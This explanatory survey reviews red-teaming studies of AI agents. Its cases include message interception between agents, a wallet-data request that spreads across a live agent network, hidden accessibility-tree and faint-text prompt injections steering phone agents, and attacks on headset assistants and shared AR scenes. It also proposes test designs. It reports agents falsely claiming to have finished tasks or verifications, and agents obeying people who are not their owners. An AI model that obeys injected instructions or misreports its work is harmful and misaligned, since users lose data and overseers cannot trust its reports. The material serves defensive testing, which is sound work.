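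In the main experiment, a language model simulated the tools' output, so Li and colleagues also ran a smaller test in OpenCode, an agent framework with working file, database and web tools, inside isolated workspaces. The attack succeeded in 40.0% of 150 cases with one model and 39.3% with another. The effect is therefore not just a product of the simulation, although these tasks also used artificial data.

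### Intercepting messages between agents

An agent can get false information from its own records, but an attacker can also alter the messages that agents send each other. He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested such an attack, which they call "Agent-in-the-Middle". The attacker can read and alter only the messages sent to one agent, the victim. The attacker knows the task but not how the agents are connected or which models they use.

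The attacker is a language model that, at each exchange, reads the intercepted messages, assesses how well its last instruction worked, and writes a new one that fits the victim's role. The victim then passes the effects on to the other agents in its normal replies. He and colleagues gave the attacker two kinds of goal. In the first, it had to make the system produce a specific wrong output. On multiple-choice questions, this was a letter that wasn't among the options, and on programming tasks, it was an extra function that scans the names of a user's files. In the second, the attacker had to make the system refuse to help.

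They built the systems in two software frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, and connected the agents in four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, lower-level agents discuss the task and send a summary to a parent agent. In a complete structure, every agent can talk to every other, and in a random one, the connections change with each task. The table gives success rates for the specific wrong outputs on physics questions and on MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

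| Framework and task | Chain | Tree | Complete | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, physics | 87.6% | 45.4% | 50.9% | 40.8% |
| Camel, physics | 77.4% | 52.3% | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| AutoGen, programming | 96.9% | 90.5% | 92.4% | 76.8% |
| Camel, programming | 98.5% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 73.1% |

The chain was the most vulnerable structure in every row, probably because no later agent compares the victim's work with another source. Discussion helped much more with the physics questions than with the extra function. The other agents could see that the physics answer was wrong, whereas the extra function left the requested program intact. Refusals were easier to cause, with success rates between 63.8% and 99.3% across all the datasets and structures.

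These figures don't isolate the effect of the structure. The chain and the complete structure had three agents, the tree had six and the random structure had four. The last agent gave the answer in chains and trees, while a separate model acting as judge gave it in the others. The choice of victim also mattered. On biology questions in AutoGen, the success rate in the tree rose from 40.7% to 67.4% when the attacker targeted a parent instead of a lower-level agent. In the complete structure, it rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the target was the third agent to speak instead of the second. The tree may therefore look safer partly because the main test attacked it near the bottom.

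The paper also reports some of the Camel results inconsistently. For biology questions, its main table gives 48.7% for the tree and 68.2% for the complete structure, but two later tables swap these figures, so these results don't show which structure was safer.

He and colleagues report no runs without the attack. This omission matters less than it would in the valve test, because a working system would rarely choose an option that doesn't exist or add a file scanner that nobody asked for. A larger limitation is that nearly all the tests used GPT-4o, which developers have since replaced several times, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

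They also attacked two existing applications in which agents play the staff of a software company. In MetaGPT, a chain without a correction step, the attack succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases whichever agent it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the chief executive or the product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when it targeted the technology officer or the programmer. ChatDev sets a goal and a required output for each phase of work, which He and colleagues think restricted what the chief executive and the product officer could pass on. The technology officer and the programmer work directly on the code.

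### Attacking a live network

The Agent-in-the-Middle systems had at most six agents and existed only for the experiment. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents that had been running for weeks. This project was separate from Microsoft's list of agent failures. Each agent acted for a person. A timer activated it every few minutes, and it could post on a forum, send private messages, make payments and trade goods. The agents had different models, instructions and memories, and they could raise or lower each other's reputations by voting.

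The researchers report four classes of attack:

- **Propagation.** They sent one agent a message, presented as a game, that told it to hand over private wallet data and pass the message on. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each one disclosed data. It then circulated for more than twelve minutes and used over 100 calls to language models.
- **Amplification.** They got one agent to post a false accusation against another and prompted a few more to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which added invented evidence.
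- **Trust capture.** Three accounts controlled by the attacker contacted an agent about a fictitious audit, and each named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own instructions.
- **Invisibility.** They asked one agent to act as an "onboarding buddy" to another. Over five messages, it collected medical and personal details about the second agent's user and passed them back. The second agent never had contact with the attacker.

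Some agents resisted the attacks. A few did not accept agreement between several accounts as proof. One agent, instructed only to protect its user's private data, began to post regular warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement about privacy that became one of the forum's top posts, and other agents later used similar language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging, but it also means that the attacks changed the network, so an attack that failed in the third week might have succeeded in the first.

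Testing a single agent cannot reproduce the spread between agents, but it could show whether that agent hands wallet data to any agent that requests it. If it does, the network has amplified an existing weakness. Microsoft Research says that tests of isolated agents cannot reproduce any of these patterns, but its post gives no results for the agents on their own, so a reader can't tell how much the interaction added.

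The results for all six agents came from one message in one run, and each agent received it only because the previous one had forwarded it. They are therefore not six independent trials and don't establish a success rate of 100%. For the other attacks, Microsoft Research uses phrases such as "many agents" without saying how many it targeted. It reports that 42 agents commented on the accusation but not how many saw it, so the response rate can't be calculated. The demonstration shows that a message can spread in this way on this platform, but not how often a new message would do so.

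*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same organisation, makes the earlier result sound larger than first reported. It describes messages that "propagated through 100+ agents", but the original post reports six agents in the test group, on a platform with over 100.

In the follow-up's own experiment, Huang and colleagues had one copy of GPT-5 sell coffee beans to another for 1,000 rounds without any special tactics, and every outcome left both sides better off. They then gave the buyer unusual tactics generated from Wikipedia articles, such as claiming that its payment software was mathematically unable to offer more than $3 a bean, and some sellers accepted a loss. Because the experiment has a control condition, a fixed definition of loss and a known number of rounds, it could be used to estimate how much the tactics changed the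 rate of losses.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), which Microsoft Research cites as earlier work, took a more open-ended approach. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes normally and sometimes as attackers. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. The study documents eleven cases, including destructive commands, agents obeying people who weren't their owners, and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another.

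Both studies are mainly observational, but Microsoft Research chose an attacker's goal for each case and describes how it set off the attack. The participants in *Agents of Chaos* explored more freely, which helps find failures that nobody has thought to test for. This freedom also makes a failure rate even harder to calculate, because the eleven cases are a selection and the twenty researchers can't be counted as twenty trials. The study also reports some failed attempts, which show some of what the agents withstood. It concludes only that these vulnerabilities exist in realistic settings, a claim that case studies can support.

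One of its findings is directly relevant to desynchronisation. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Microsoft Research similarly saw an agent claim to have finished a verification that didn't appear in the logs. A person or agent that relies on such a report is then wrong about the status of the task, even if nobody has delayed or altered a message.

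### Running a coordination test

A coordination test measures what happens when one agent gets late or false information from another. The plant's valve test is a simple example, which the team can extend to cover what happens after the assistant gives a wrong direction.

The team first maps the dependencies by noting, for each fact that more than one participant needs, who writes it, who reads it, when they read it again, and what they do next. At the plant, the team traces the valve number from the planning agent to the technician. The map should include anything the assistant stores, since an old valve number might remain in its memory after the job. It should also show how an agent could discover an error. If agents can only confirm a fact through the same message service, an attacker who controls that service also controls the confirmation, much as the three false auditors did on Microsoft's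 platform.

Next, the team chooses one link, ideally one with a long gap between the last check and an action that is hard to undo. The team should first measure the gap in normal operation, because a ten-second delay matters little if the assistant usually rereads the plan once a minute. Results in the Agent-in-the-Middle tests varied greatly with the victim's position, so a team with enough time should repeat the test at a second link. The plant's team chooses the link from the planning agent to the assistant, because the assistant's answer is the last step before the technician acts.

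The team then varies delay and content separately. It runs four conditions:

- the update is true and arrives on time;
- the update is true but arrives late;
- the update arrives on time but names the wrong valve;
- the update is true and on time but changes something irrelevant, such as the spelling of the technician's name.

The third condition needs its own threat model, because the attacker in the original valve test could hold messages back but not alter them. The last condition shows how often a safeguard stops work unnecessarily. The team can also test several delays, or add a fifth condition in which a false update arrives late.

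During each trial, the team records which version of the state each agent has. The simplest way is to number every version of the plan and log which one each agent last received. Asking the assistant which version it has is a poor substitute, because the question may prompt it to look up the plan and its answer may be wrong. The original valve test ended two minutes after the change, which is too soon to see a correction, so these trials run for ten minutes. The record of one trial with a late update might look like this:

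| Time after the change | Event | Shared plan | Assistant's latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The planning agent changes valve A to valve B | 2 (valve B) | 1 (valve A) |
| 0:30 | The technician asks, and the assistant answers "valve A" without looking up the plan | 2 (valve B) | 1 (valve A) |
| 2:00 | The delayed update arrives | 2 (valve B) | 2 (valve B) |
| 2:10 | The assistant tells the technician to use valve B instead | 2 (valve B) | 2 (valve B) |

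The team uses these records to measure failure, detection and recovery. The trial above counts as a failure despite the later correction. The assistant would have detected the problem in time if it had looked up the plan at 0:30 or warned that its information might be old. Recovery means the assistant corrects the technician and its records match the real plan again. Here, recovery took 100 seconds from the wrong answer and ten seconds from the arrival of the update. The team reports recovery separately from failure.

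Two systems with the same failure rate can differ widely in how often they recover. Suppose each gives the wrong direction in 20 of 200 trials. One corrects itself in 18 of those 20 as soon as the update arrives, and the other never does. The plant might make the first system safer by shortening the longest possible delay, but the second would still need a change that makes it act on updates.

The team should also check for effects that outlast the job. After each trial, before resetting the assistant's memory, the team can start a new session and ask about the same section of pipe. If the assistant names valve A again, its records still contain the old instruction, even though the technician received the correction.

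## Testing whether the user and the agent see the same thing

The coordination test compares the assistant's copy of the plan with the real one. It leaves out the technician, who can see the pipes and the labels in the headset and might notice a wrong direction. The technician's check works best when the assistant has the same information about the scene. Often it doesn't, even when every message arrives on time, because software receives a scene in a different form from the one people see.

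### How the two views differ

Many phone agents read an app's accessibility tree, a structured list of the interface's buttons, text and labels. Android provides it for tools such as screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind users. The tree can contain text that the screen doesn't show, such as the label "Search" for a magnifying-glass icon. The app's developer writes these labels, so a malicious developer can put an instruction to the agent in one.

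Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026), in *Not an A11y*, built an app that displayed harmless text but had a hidden instruction in its accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to summarise the text, and the instruction told it to open the phone's settings and report the build number. In MobileRun, one of two agent frameworks they tested, the agent also received a screenshot in half of the 40 trials. The screenshot didn't show the instruction, but overall the attack succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with it and 16 of 20 without it. In the trials with a screenshot, the agent had evidence that the instruction was hidden from the user, but it wasn't set up to compare the screenshot with the accessibility tree.

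Deivasigamani and colleagues recorded separately whether the agent adopted the instruction, took an unauthorised step, and finished the attacker's task. In the other framework, Mobile-Use, one model took an unauthorised step in four of five trials but finished the task, reporting the build number, in only two. Counting only completed attacks would have missed half of the trials with unauthorised steps.

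The user's and the agent's views can also differ without an attack. According to *Tactile* (2026), the accessibility trees of real applications are often incomplete, out of date or misleading. Agents also direct their attention differently from people, so they may overlook a subtle opt-out link that a person would find (*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, 2025).

Agents that use only screenshots avoid the problem of hidden labels, but a screenshot can still differ from what the user sees. It copies the whole image the software produced, including any part that the front camera covers. On some phones, an app can draw a button there that the agent sees in the screenshot but the user sees only partly or not at all. An app can also write text in a colour that almost matches the background, and a model may detect the slight difference in pixels and read words that people overlook.

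### Steering phone agents to a decoy

Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Differently*, tested phone agents with hidden labels, content behind the camera and faint text. They call the resulting mismatch "human-agent UI desynchronization" (UI means user interface). They assume an attacker who publishes an altered version of an app. The attacker has to choose the misleading content before release and can't see the user's later instructions or modify the agent.

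The attack is designed to make the agent press a decoy, a harmless button the researchers added. In one case, the user asked the agent to share a meeting summary with a colleague. A false notice that the account needed verification appeared in faint text, and the agent pressed the decoy instead of sharing the file.

The benchmark has 546 tasks in 13 open-source applications. It combines existing tasks, rewritten versions of them, new tasks the applications support, and requests the applications can't fulfil, such as sending a text message from a note-taking app. The researchers used 40% of the supported tasks to tune the misleading content and held out the other 60%, along with all the unsupported requests, for evaluation. No evaluation instruction appeared word for word in the tuning set, but some may have had the same goal as a tuning task, because the benchmark includes several versions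 of the same request.

The researchers tested five agent frameworks with three models. Three frameworks read only text, one reads only screenshots, and one reads both. They left out one of the 15 combinations because it completed just 4.2% of tasks even without an attack.

In the static test, the researchers edited the agent's input directly and checked whether its first action was to select the decoy. The attack's average success rate was 77.4%. In the dynamic test, they installed altered applications on phones or emulators and gave the agent five steps in which to select the decoy. The average success rate was 67.2%, with a range of 33.3% to 98.5% across individual combinations and task types. They ran each task three times and counted the attack as successful if it misled the agent at least twice, so these rates count tasks rather than individual runs.

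The attack's average success rate was about ten percentage points lower in the dynamic test, which used a working application, than in the static test, but the tests also had different step limits. An agent that ignores the decoy at first and selects it on the third step counts as a failure of the attack in the static test and a success in the dynamic one. The extra steps tend to raise the dynamic rate, while problems with building the attack into a real application tend to lower it. For agents that use screenshots, the most common reason for a lower dynamic rate was that the agent didn't recognise the misleading content. To isolate the effect of the working application, the researchers would need to report how often the agent's first action in the dynamic test selected the decoy.

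Li, Geng and colleagues don't report how often agents selected the decoy without the misleading content. The original applications have no decoy, so a useful control would keep the decoy button, give it a neutral label and remove the false messages. The missing baseline matters because agents also press wrong buttons when nobody is attacking them. *Chart the Invisible* (2026) reports that when the right target is hidden, agents often click a visible wrong one instead of exploring. An agent that has to send a text message from a note-taking app has no right target, so it might try any prominent button.

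The closest substitute is an experiment in which the researchers removed some of their changes. For the text-only agents, the only change left was probably the decoy itself, because an agent can't select a button that isn't there. AutoDroid, one of these agents, selected the decoy in 96.9% of tasks with that single change and 90.8% with all the changes, so the false messages seem to have added nothing for AutoDroid. For the other two, the rate rose from 36.9% to 66.4% and from 53.7% to 82.2% when the researchers added the other changes, so the messages probably had a large effect. But even the single decoy had a label designed to attract the agent, so none of these figures is a true control rate.

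### Types of false cue and the effect of more reasoning

The researchers compared three ways of making the decoy attractive, using standard wording that they hadn't tuned for each application. Making a false claim about the app's state, such as saying it wasn't ready for use, succeeded in 42.3% of cases on average. Presenting the decoy as a quicker route to the user's goal succeeded in 21.4%, and recommending it as safer or more popular succeeded in 11.7%. They suggest that false claims work best because they affect how the agent interprets everything that follows.

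Combining two types was more effective. A false state with a false route succeeded in 69.3% of cases, and the best individual pair reached 84.8%. A red team that tests each cue separately could therefore seriously underestimate an attacker who combines them.

The attack succeeded more often when the model reasoned more. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite running in AutoDroid at four levels of reasoning, the dynamic success rate on supported tasks rose from 43.3% at the lowest level to 56.7%, 72.1% and 79.1%. On unsupported tasks, it rose from 46.3% to 81.4%. Li, Geng and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning gives the model more chances to treat the false information as relevant evidence. It may also make the model more careful to complete a required step first, which would be sensible if the requirement were real.

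This result comes from one model in one text-only agent, so it doesn't show that more reasoning makes screenshot-based agents more vulnerable. Without a control, it is also unclear whether extra reasoning made the model more responsive to the false messages or just more likely to try the decoy.

### What people noticed

To test whether users would notice the faint text, the researchers showed 186 people screenshots of an altered application. On first viewing, 88.7% reported nothing unusual. The others mentioned things such as a missing back button, but nobody mentioned the text. After the researchers told the participants where to look, 37.1% still couldn't see it, and about 21.5% could make it out only by zooming in or increasing the brightness.

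Another nine people used the application on their own phones. All nine completed their task without noticing the text, and only two could faintly see it after the researchers pointed it out.

These results are good evidence that people overlook this text when they have no reason to search for it. But the participants looked at screenshots or used the app themselves, and none supervised an agent. Someone who saw an agent press an unexpected button might stop the agent without noticing the text. A test of human oversight would need to measure how often people do this.

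### Assistants in headsets and glasses

In headsets and glasses, an attacker can alter the scene, the model's input or its answer. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated attacks on four systems. Three of the attacks used the malicious software package from their threat model, while the attack on the Ray-Ban glasses only required changing the physical surroundings.

| System | What the attacker altered | What the user could get |
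|---|---|---|
| QuestCameraKit on a Meta Quest 3 headset | The software sent a second question, and the answer to it played over the real answer | An unrelated story, or directions away from a door |
| Meta AI on Ray-Ban glasses | Stickers on products, or text on a screen in front of the camera | The wrong calorie count, or an advert instead of a description |
| Google's XR-Objects on Android | Faint virtual text in the image sent to the model | A drink priced at $9,999, or a false claim that a product contained no allergens |
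| Microsoft's LLMR on a HoloLens 2 headset | Extra text in the user's request for a virtual object | A cube instead of a sphere, an invisible object that blocked the controls, or code that recorded the user's location |

The attack on XR-Objects most resembles the phone study. XR-Objects sends the model a screenshot of the scene with its virtual objects, so text that is hard for the user to see becomes part of the model's input. But in the QuestCameraKit attack, the model can answer the user's question correctly and the user still hears something else. A tester who checked only the model's input and output for that question would miss the attack.

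Zhang and colleagues report individual examples without success rates, and they didn't test how users reacted. Some of the failures happened without an attacker. The Ray-Ban assistant gave instructions for washing a pile of dishes that had a mobile phone in it, and told the user how long to microwave a bowl containing a metal spoon. A test with a misleading sticker in either scene would therefore need a control run without the sticker.

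To prevent these attacks, Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers hide the signals that show when a user is asking a question, keep the assistant's instructions private, limit access to images that contain virtual content, and mark which parts of an image are virtual. They also recommend using the strongest models available. They tested only one defence, which used GPT-5 to look for malicious code and instructions in the LLMR attack. GPT-5 detected 6 of 14 cases. All 14 were malicious, so the test could not measure false alarms.

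*Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks using misleading text in physical scenes succeeded. The team took more than 200 photographs with Meta smart glasses and tested 12 models. For the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL-235B, the attack success rate fell from 66.7% when the text was one metre away to 28.6% at 2.5 metres. The abstract gives a maximum success rate of 60% in real-world settings, but the detailed results include 100% for this model on three of the six tasks.

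Some of their text was in Chinese or German, which a wearer might not understand. In that case, comparing the user's image with the model's would reveal no difference, even though only the model could read the words. The researchers acknowledge that their text was still fairly noticeable, so the success rates mainly measure how models respond to it and don't establish that wearers would miss it.

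### Detecting contradictory virtual content

One possible defence is a second model that checks virtual content for signs of manipulation. *Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a detector that compares the real scene with the augmented view. In one example, a virtual shape turns the "3" on a motorway exit sign into an "8". A detector that received only the augmented view might miss this, because "Exit 8" is a plausible sign. The pair's earlier detector, *ViDDAR* (2025), looks for virtual content that blocks real objects or changes their meaning.

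The newer detector was 88.94% accurate on 452 pairs of videos and took about seven seconds. Someone walking at a normal pace covers roughly ten metres in that time, so a warning about an exit sign could easily arrive too late.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models under Contradictory Virtual Content Attacks in Augmented Reality*, Xiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 models, given only the augmented view, could find virtual items that contradicted each other, such as an arrow pointing left beside the words "turn right". Half of the 312 videos they recorded on a Meta Quest 3 contained a contradiction, so guessing would be right about half the time.

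| Model and input | Accuracy | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, one frame | 88.14% | 19.29 seconds |
| GPT-4o, three frames | 84.62% | 7.26 seconds |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, one frame | 58.01% | 4.14 seconds |

A detector of this kind looks for disagreement between virtual items, so it will miss a single false label, such as the "dig safe" sign, or two false labels that agree with each other. Newer models may be faster or more accurate, but they won't remove this limitation.

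The scoring also makes the results harder to interpret. Xiu and colleagues labelled each video by whether it contained a contradiction, but their final yes-or-no question to the model was whether the content could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm. A model could reasonably answer "yes" for a video with no contradiction if a virtual object was distracting.

A detector that is accurate on a balanced set of videos can still raise mostly false alarms in everyday use, where contradictions are probably rare. Suppose it is right 88% of the time, both for scenes with a contradiction and for scenes without one, and 10 of 1,000 scenes contain a contradiction. It will flag about 9 of those 10 but also raise about 119 false alarms. Users may soon learn to ignore warnings that are usually wrong.

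### A two-view test

A two-view test compares what the user and the agent each receive, conclude from it, and then do. Suppose the plan at the plant is to close valve B. The headset displays a virtual label on every valve, and the assistant receives each label with a hidden description. An attacker who can edit the descriptions, but not the plan, adds a false note to B's description that the valve is out of service.

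The team first captures both views at the same moment. It pauses the simulated scene so that a delay can't cause any difference between them, then saves the exact text and images the model received, including any resizing or cropping. For the technician's view, the team places a camera behind the headset's lens, because a screen recording may contain things the physical display doesn't show. If the user is blind and relies on a screen reader, the team should record the screen reader's speech, which may include the hidden descriptions.

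The team then lists the differences and marks those that could affect the job. The list should include content that appears in both views but only one participant can read, such as a note in a foreign language.

Next, the team asks the technician and the assistant separately which valve to close and why. The question shouldn't mention the label, since this would prompt them to check it. The team puts the question to a copy of the assistant's session so that answering it doesn't affect the real one. The assistant's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision, a problem Deivasigamani and colleagues acknowledge with the reasoning records in their study. The question may also make the technician more careful, so the team should leave it out of some trials and see whether behaviour changes.

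Finally, the team lets the scene continue and observes what happens. One trial might look like this:

| | Technician | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| View of valve B | The label "Valve B" | The same label, with a hidden note that the valve is out of service |
| Answer to "Which valve should be closed?" | B | A |
| Action | Questions the direction and checks the plan | Directs the technician to A |

The attack misled the assistant, but the technician prevented the error. The team should report both results, because a technician who is tired or new to the plant might have followed the direction.

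The team can add three conditions to the control, which has no hidden note: a harmless hidden note, such as the date of the last inspection; the false note hidden from the technician; and the false note visible to both the technician and the assistant. The harmless note shows whether extra text alone confuses the assistant.

Comparing the two false-note conditions shows how much hiding the note matters. Hiding it may not help the attacker, because a technician who can't see the note still expects to close valve B and may object when the assistant names A. If the note is visible, the technician may spot the attack, but may also believe the note and go to valve A without checking. The technician and the assistant would then agree on the wrong valve, so the team also has to compare their answers with the plan.

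### Checking what a defence costs

The plant could remove everything from the assistant's input that the technician can't see. This would block the hidden note, but it would also remove useful descriptions, such as the label that identifies an icon as a search button. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest flagging content that appears in the accessibility tree but not in the screenshot. They haven't tested this, and a check that flagged every hidden label would interrupt many ordinary tasks.

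Defences that alter images can have similar drawbacks. Li, Geng and colleagues propose blurring or compressing screenshots to remove faint text, but warn that doing this too much could make agents worse at normal tasks. At the plant, too much blurring or compression might make a small valve number unreadable. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a more selective filter, which finds text in an image, uses a language model to score how likely it is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs only the high-scoring parts. On questions about whether the way ahead was safe, the filter cut the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B from 100% to 15.3%. The researchers say the filter has a limited effect on ordinary use, but they give no measurements.

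The plant's team should run the assistant with and without the defence, on both attacked and ordinary jobs. It should record wrong directions, completed jobs, needless warnings and added delay. The ordinary jobs should include some with harmless hidden text.

Suppose the defence reduces wrong directions from 60 to 10 in 200 attacked trials, but the assistant also refuses to answer in 40 of 200 ordinary trials, up from none. Some of the reduction in wrong directions may come from the assistant refusing more often, and technicians who can't get an answer may stop using it.

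## Testing people in shared and altered mixed-reality scenes

The two-view test involves one technician, but on many jobs at the plant two technicians work together. One names the valve and the other turns it. A partner can catch errors, provided both headsets show the same labels in the same places. Testing whether this works requires people, and trials with people are harder to compare because a red team can't reset their memory between trials as it can an agent's.

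### How headsets agree on a scene

Each headset measures positions from its own starting point. If one technician puts the headset on at the door and another puts it on beside the pump, the same coordinates refer to different places. The headsets need a common reference point, or "spatial anchor". Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAESAR*, describe how this works in a search-and-rescue game that they built to test attacks on teams wearing Meta headsets:

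1. Each user sets up a virtual model of the room that matches its real floor, walls and tables.
2. The headsets join the same network session.
3. One headset creates an anchor, such as a point on the floor, and shares it.
4. The other headset finds that point in its own model and converts its coordinates to match.
5. Both headsets display a set of axes at the anchor, so that the users can check that they see it in the same place.

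In 50 measurements, the first headset took an average of 2.7 seconds to connect and create the anchor and 8.6 seconds to share it, and the second took 4.6 seconds to load it. Later updates took about 0.09 seconds.

A small error in this process can noticeably misplace a label that is far from the anchor. If one headset's estimate of its direction is wrong by two degrees, a label ten metres from the anchor appears about 35 centimetres from its proper place (10 × tan 2° ≈ 0.35), which could be enough to move it from one valve to the next.

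The headsets also have to have the same set of virtual objects. In CAESAR, the first headset to join creates these objects and controls most of them. When another player uses a medical kit, that player's headset sends the first one a request to remove it for everyone. If the request or the reply arrives late, one player still sees a kit that the other has already used.

False data can also give people different versions of a scene if it reaches only one headset.

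### Putting false objects into shared scenes

Slocum and colleagues tested whether an ordinary user could add or retrieve virtual objects without being at the right location. They attacked three systems: Google's Cloud Anchor, which stores small scenes such as a room; Google's Geospatial API, which attaches objects to places covered by Street View; and Mapillary, Meta's street-mapping service, which accepts photographs from the public.

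Cloud Anchor recognises a place mainly from camera images, so a photograph can substitute for the place. The researchers pointed a phone at a picture of a location on a computer monitor. In a "remote read", they retrieved an object that someone had placed at the real location. In a "remote write", they placed an object there for a later visitor to see. In another remote write, they included a distinctive item, a marked piece of paper with a spinner on it, and later put it in the real location to help the visitor's phone recognise the scene.

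They made 16 attempts at each of six locations, first with a picture that closely matched the real scene and then with extra clutter in one of the two. Adding up their results gives these totals:

| Attack on Cloud Anchor | Close match | Added clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Remote read | 76 of 96 (79%) | 56 of 96 (58%) |
| Remote write | 56 of 96 (58%) | 48 of 96 (50%) |
| Remote write with a distinctive item | 78 of 96 (81%) | 73 of 96 (76%) |

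The totals combine locations with very different results. With a close match, the remote write succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts at an outdoor pool but only one of 16 in a garden. Slocum and colleagues explain that the garden had few flat surfaces, which made legitimate writes equally unreliable. The low rate there therefore reflects a general weakness of the system rather than good protection.

The distinctive item was meant to let an attacker choose when the false object appeared. It made the object more likely to appear but gave poor control over timing, because the victim's phone still displayed the object about half the time when the item was absent.

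The Geospatial API also uses satellite positioning, which the researchers faked with a phone app. They placed 23 virtual objects around a university campus and retrieved all of them remotely when the phone was half a metre from the picture. They counted a retrieval as successful if it worked in fewer than three tries, so this 100% success rate isn't directly comparable with the rates for Cloud Anchor.

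Researchers swapped the location data attached to Mapillary photographs from different places, and the service accepted all 15 altered sequences. It also accepted photographs with a fake stop sign edited in and added the sign to its map. Mapillary has no public augmented-reality display, so the researchers tested only whether the real service accepted false data, and used its open-source software to build a viewer that reconstructs what a victim might see. There, a "dig safe" sign appeared beside an underground gas line.

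As a defence, they trained a model to compare colour images with readings from a depth camera, which can detect that a monitor is flat. On three scenes that weren't in its training data, the model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 79%. Many phones have no depth camera, and the check wouldn't prevent the Mapillary attack, in which the attacker uploads photographs taken earlier.

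Slocum and colleagues used only their own devices and accounts, and no participants viewed the altered scenes. Their results show how easily someone can add false objects to a scene, but other experiments are needed to learn how people respond to them.

### The first perceptual manipulation tests

Tseng and colleagues introduced the term "perceptual manipulation attack" after workshops in 2022 on how altered virtual scenes might harm people. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested such attacks on 21 people wearing headsets. The participants used a real computer monitor to do three tasks, which measured reaction speed, sustained attention and focus. The attacks added virtual content designed to interfere with what participants saw or heard, or with their awareness of their surroundings.

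In most of the tasks, participants practised without the headset, repeated the task with the headset but no virtual content, and then did it again under attack. Cheng and colleagues found that the attacks disrupted performance and that people also slowed down in later periods without an attack.

The attacked round always came last, so practice should have improved performance in it. The study may therefore underestimate the harm, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of malicious content from that of virtual content in general, since a harmless animation might have distracted people too. Cheng and colleagues left out harmless content on purpose, because developers could design it in many ways and some of it might also affect perception. A red team testing a particular application can use that application's normal content as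 the control.

### Redirected clicks and blocked objects

A person working with a partner could also explain strange events as something the partner did. Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025), in *Just stop doing everything for now!*, studied this with ten pairs of students. The partners sat in separate rooms, wore Microsoft HoloLens 2 headsets and talked over an audio link. They turned paper shapes into virtual objects and arranged them to match a picture of a rocket.

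Each pair did the task three times, once without an attack and once with each of two attacks. In "click redirection", a participant who tried to move one object moved a different one. In "spatial occlusion", an invisible box blocked the ray that participants used to select objects from a distance. They could still move the objects by walking up and reaching inside the box. The software chose the affected objects or area separately for each participant, so partners had different problems.

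The researchers warned participants beforehand that attacks might occur and gave them a list of common computer attacks. The table shows average completion times, participants' ratings of their own performance out of five, and roughly how many suspected an attack.

| Condition | Time | Own rating | Suspected an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5.25 minutes | 3.35 | 30% |
| Spatial occlusion | 6.54 minutes | 3.50 | Under 50% |
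| Click redirection | 8.54 minutes | 2.85 | About 70% |

In the unattacked condition, nearly a third of participants suspected an attack, usually because the headset had misread a pinch gesture. Above this baseline, click redirection raised suspicion by about 40 percentage points, but spatial occlusion raised it by less than 20. Without the control, a tester reading the last column might have concluded that participants noticed far more attacks than they did.

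Only the difference in time between click redirection and no attack was statistically significant. The ratings were too close to show that occlusion made people more confident, but nothing in them suggests that participants realised they had become slower.

Recordings also showed behaviour that participants didn't report. Under spatial occlusion, about two-thirds didn't mention the workaround they had used. Most of these had walked up to the object and grabbed it, but only one participant in the study mentioned doing so, so testers relying on a questionnaire alone would have missed the most common response to the attack.

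Partners sometimes helped each other, especially with click redirection. One participant asked their partner to move all the objects for them. But when people didn't recognise an attack, they sometimes blamed each other. One participant found that a finished part of the rocket had changed and told their partner to stop touching things, although the partner had moved nothing. In another round, that partner said something was blocking their ray, but the first participant, who didn't have this problem, didn't respond.

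### When practice looks like an effect of the attack

Sajid and colleagues ran two pilot studies before the main one. In the first, with four pairs, the unattacked round always came first, and participants rated the system as less usable in that round than under attack. In the second, with four other pairs, the researchers varied the order, and the unattacked round received the best rating, at 3.88 out of five, against 3.35 and 3.12 for the attacked rounds. The order of the rounds probably explains the different results, because people were still learning to use the headset in the first round. But the pilots don't prove this, because the researchers also changed the task, removed the time limit, replaced one attack and began warning people about attacks.

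The same problem affects the main result from CAESAR. Zhu and colleagues built four classes of attack into their game:

- display attacks, which slow or distort what the user sees;
- content attacks, which show false messages or move an object's image away from the place where it takes effect;
- attacks on the user's data, which record head and eye movements;
- network and computing attacks, which delay shared objects or overload the headset.

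The tests covered only display delays, using a lower frame rate and a longer gap between a player's action and its visible result. These changes disrupted each player's own view. The attack that delays shared objects, which could give teammates different versions of the scene, remains untested.

The study had 22 participants in 11 teams of two. Each team searched five virtual floors for hostages, spending about four minutes on each. Zhu and colleagues had planned a second mission, but some teams ran out of time, so the analysis covers only the first. Every team had the same delays in the same order. The table rearranges the published rescue times by floor and adds the results for each team's first rescue.

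| Floor | Delay | Rescues timed | Average time per rescue | First rescue compared with floor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 11 | 56.2 seconds | |
| 2 | 17 ms | 15 | 61.8 seconds | No significant difference reported |
| 3 | 62 ms | 30 | 37.0 seconds | Sooner |
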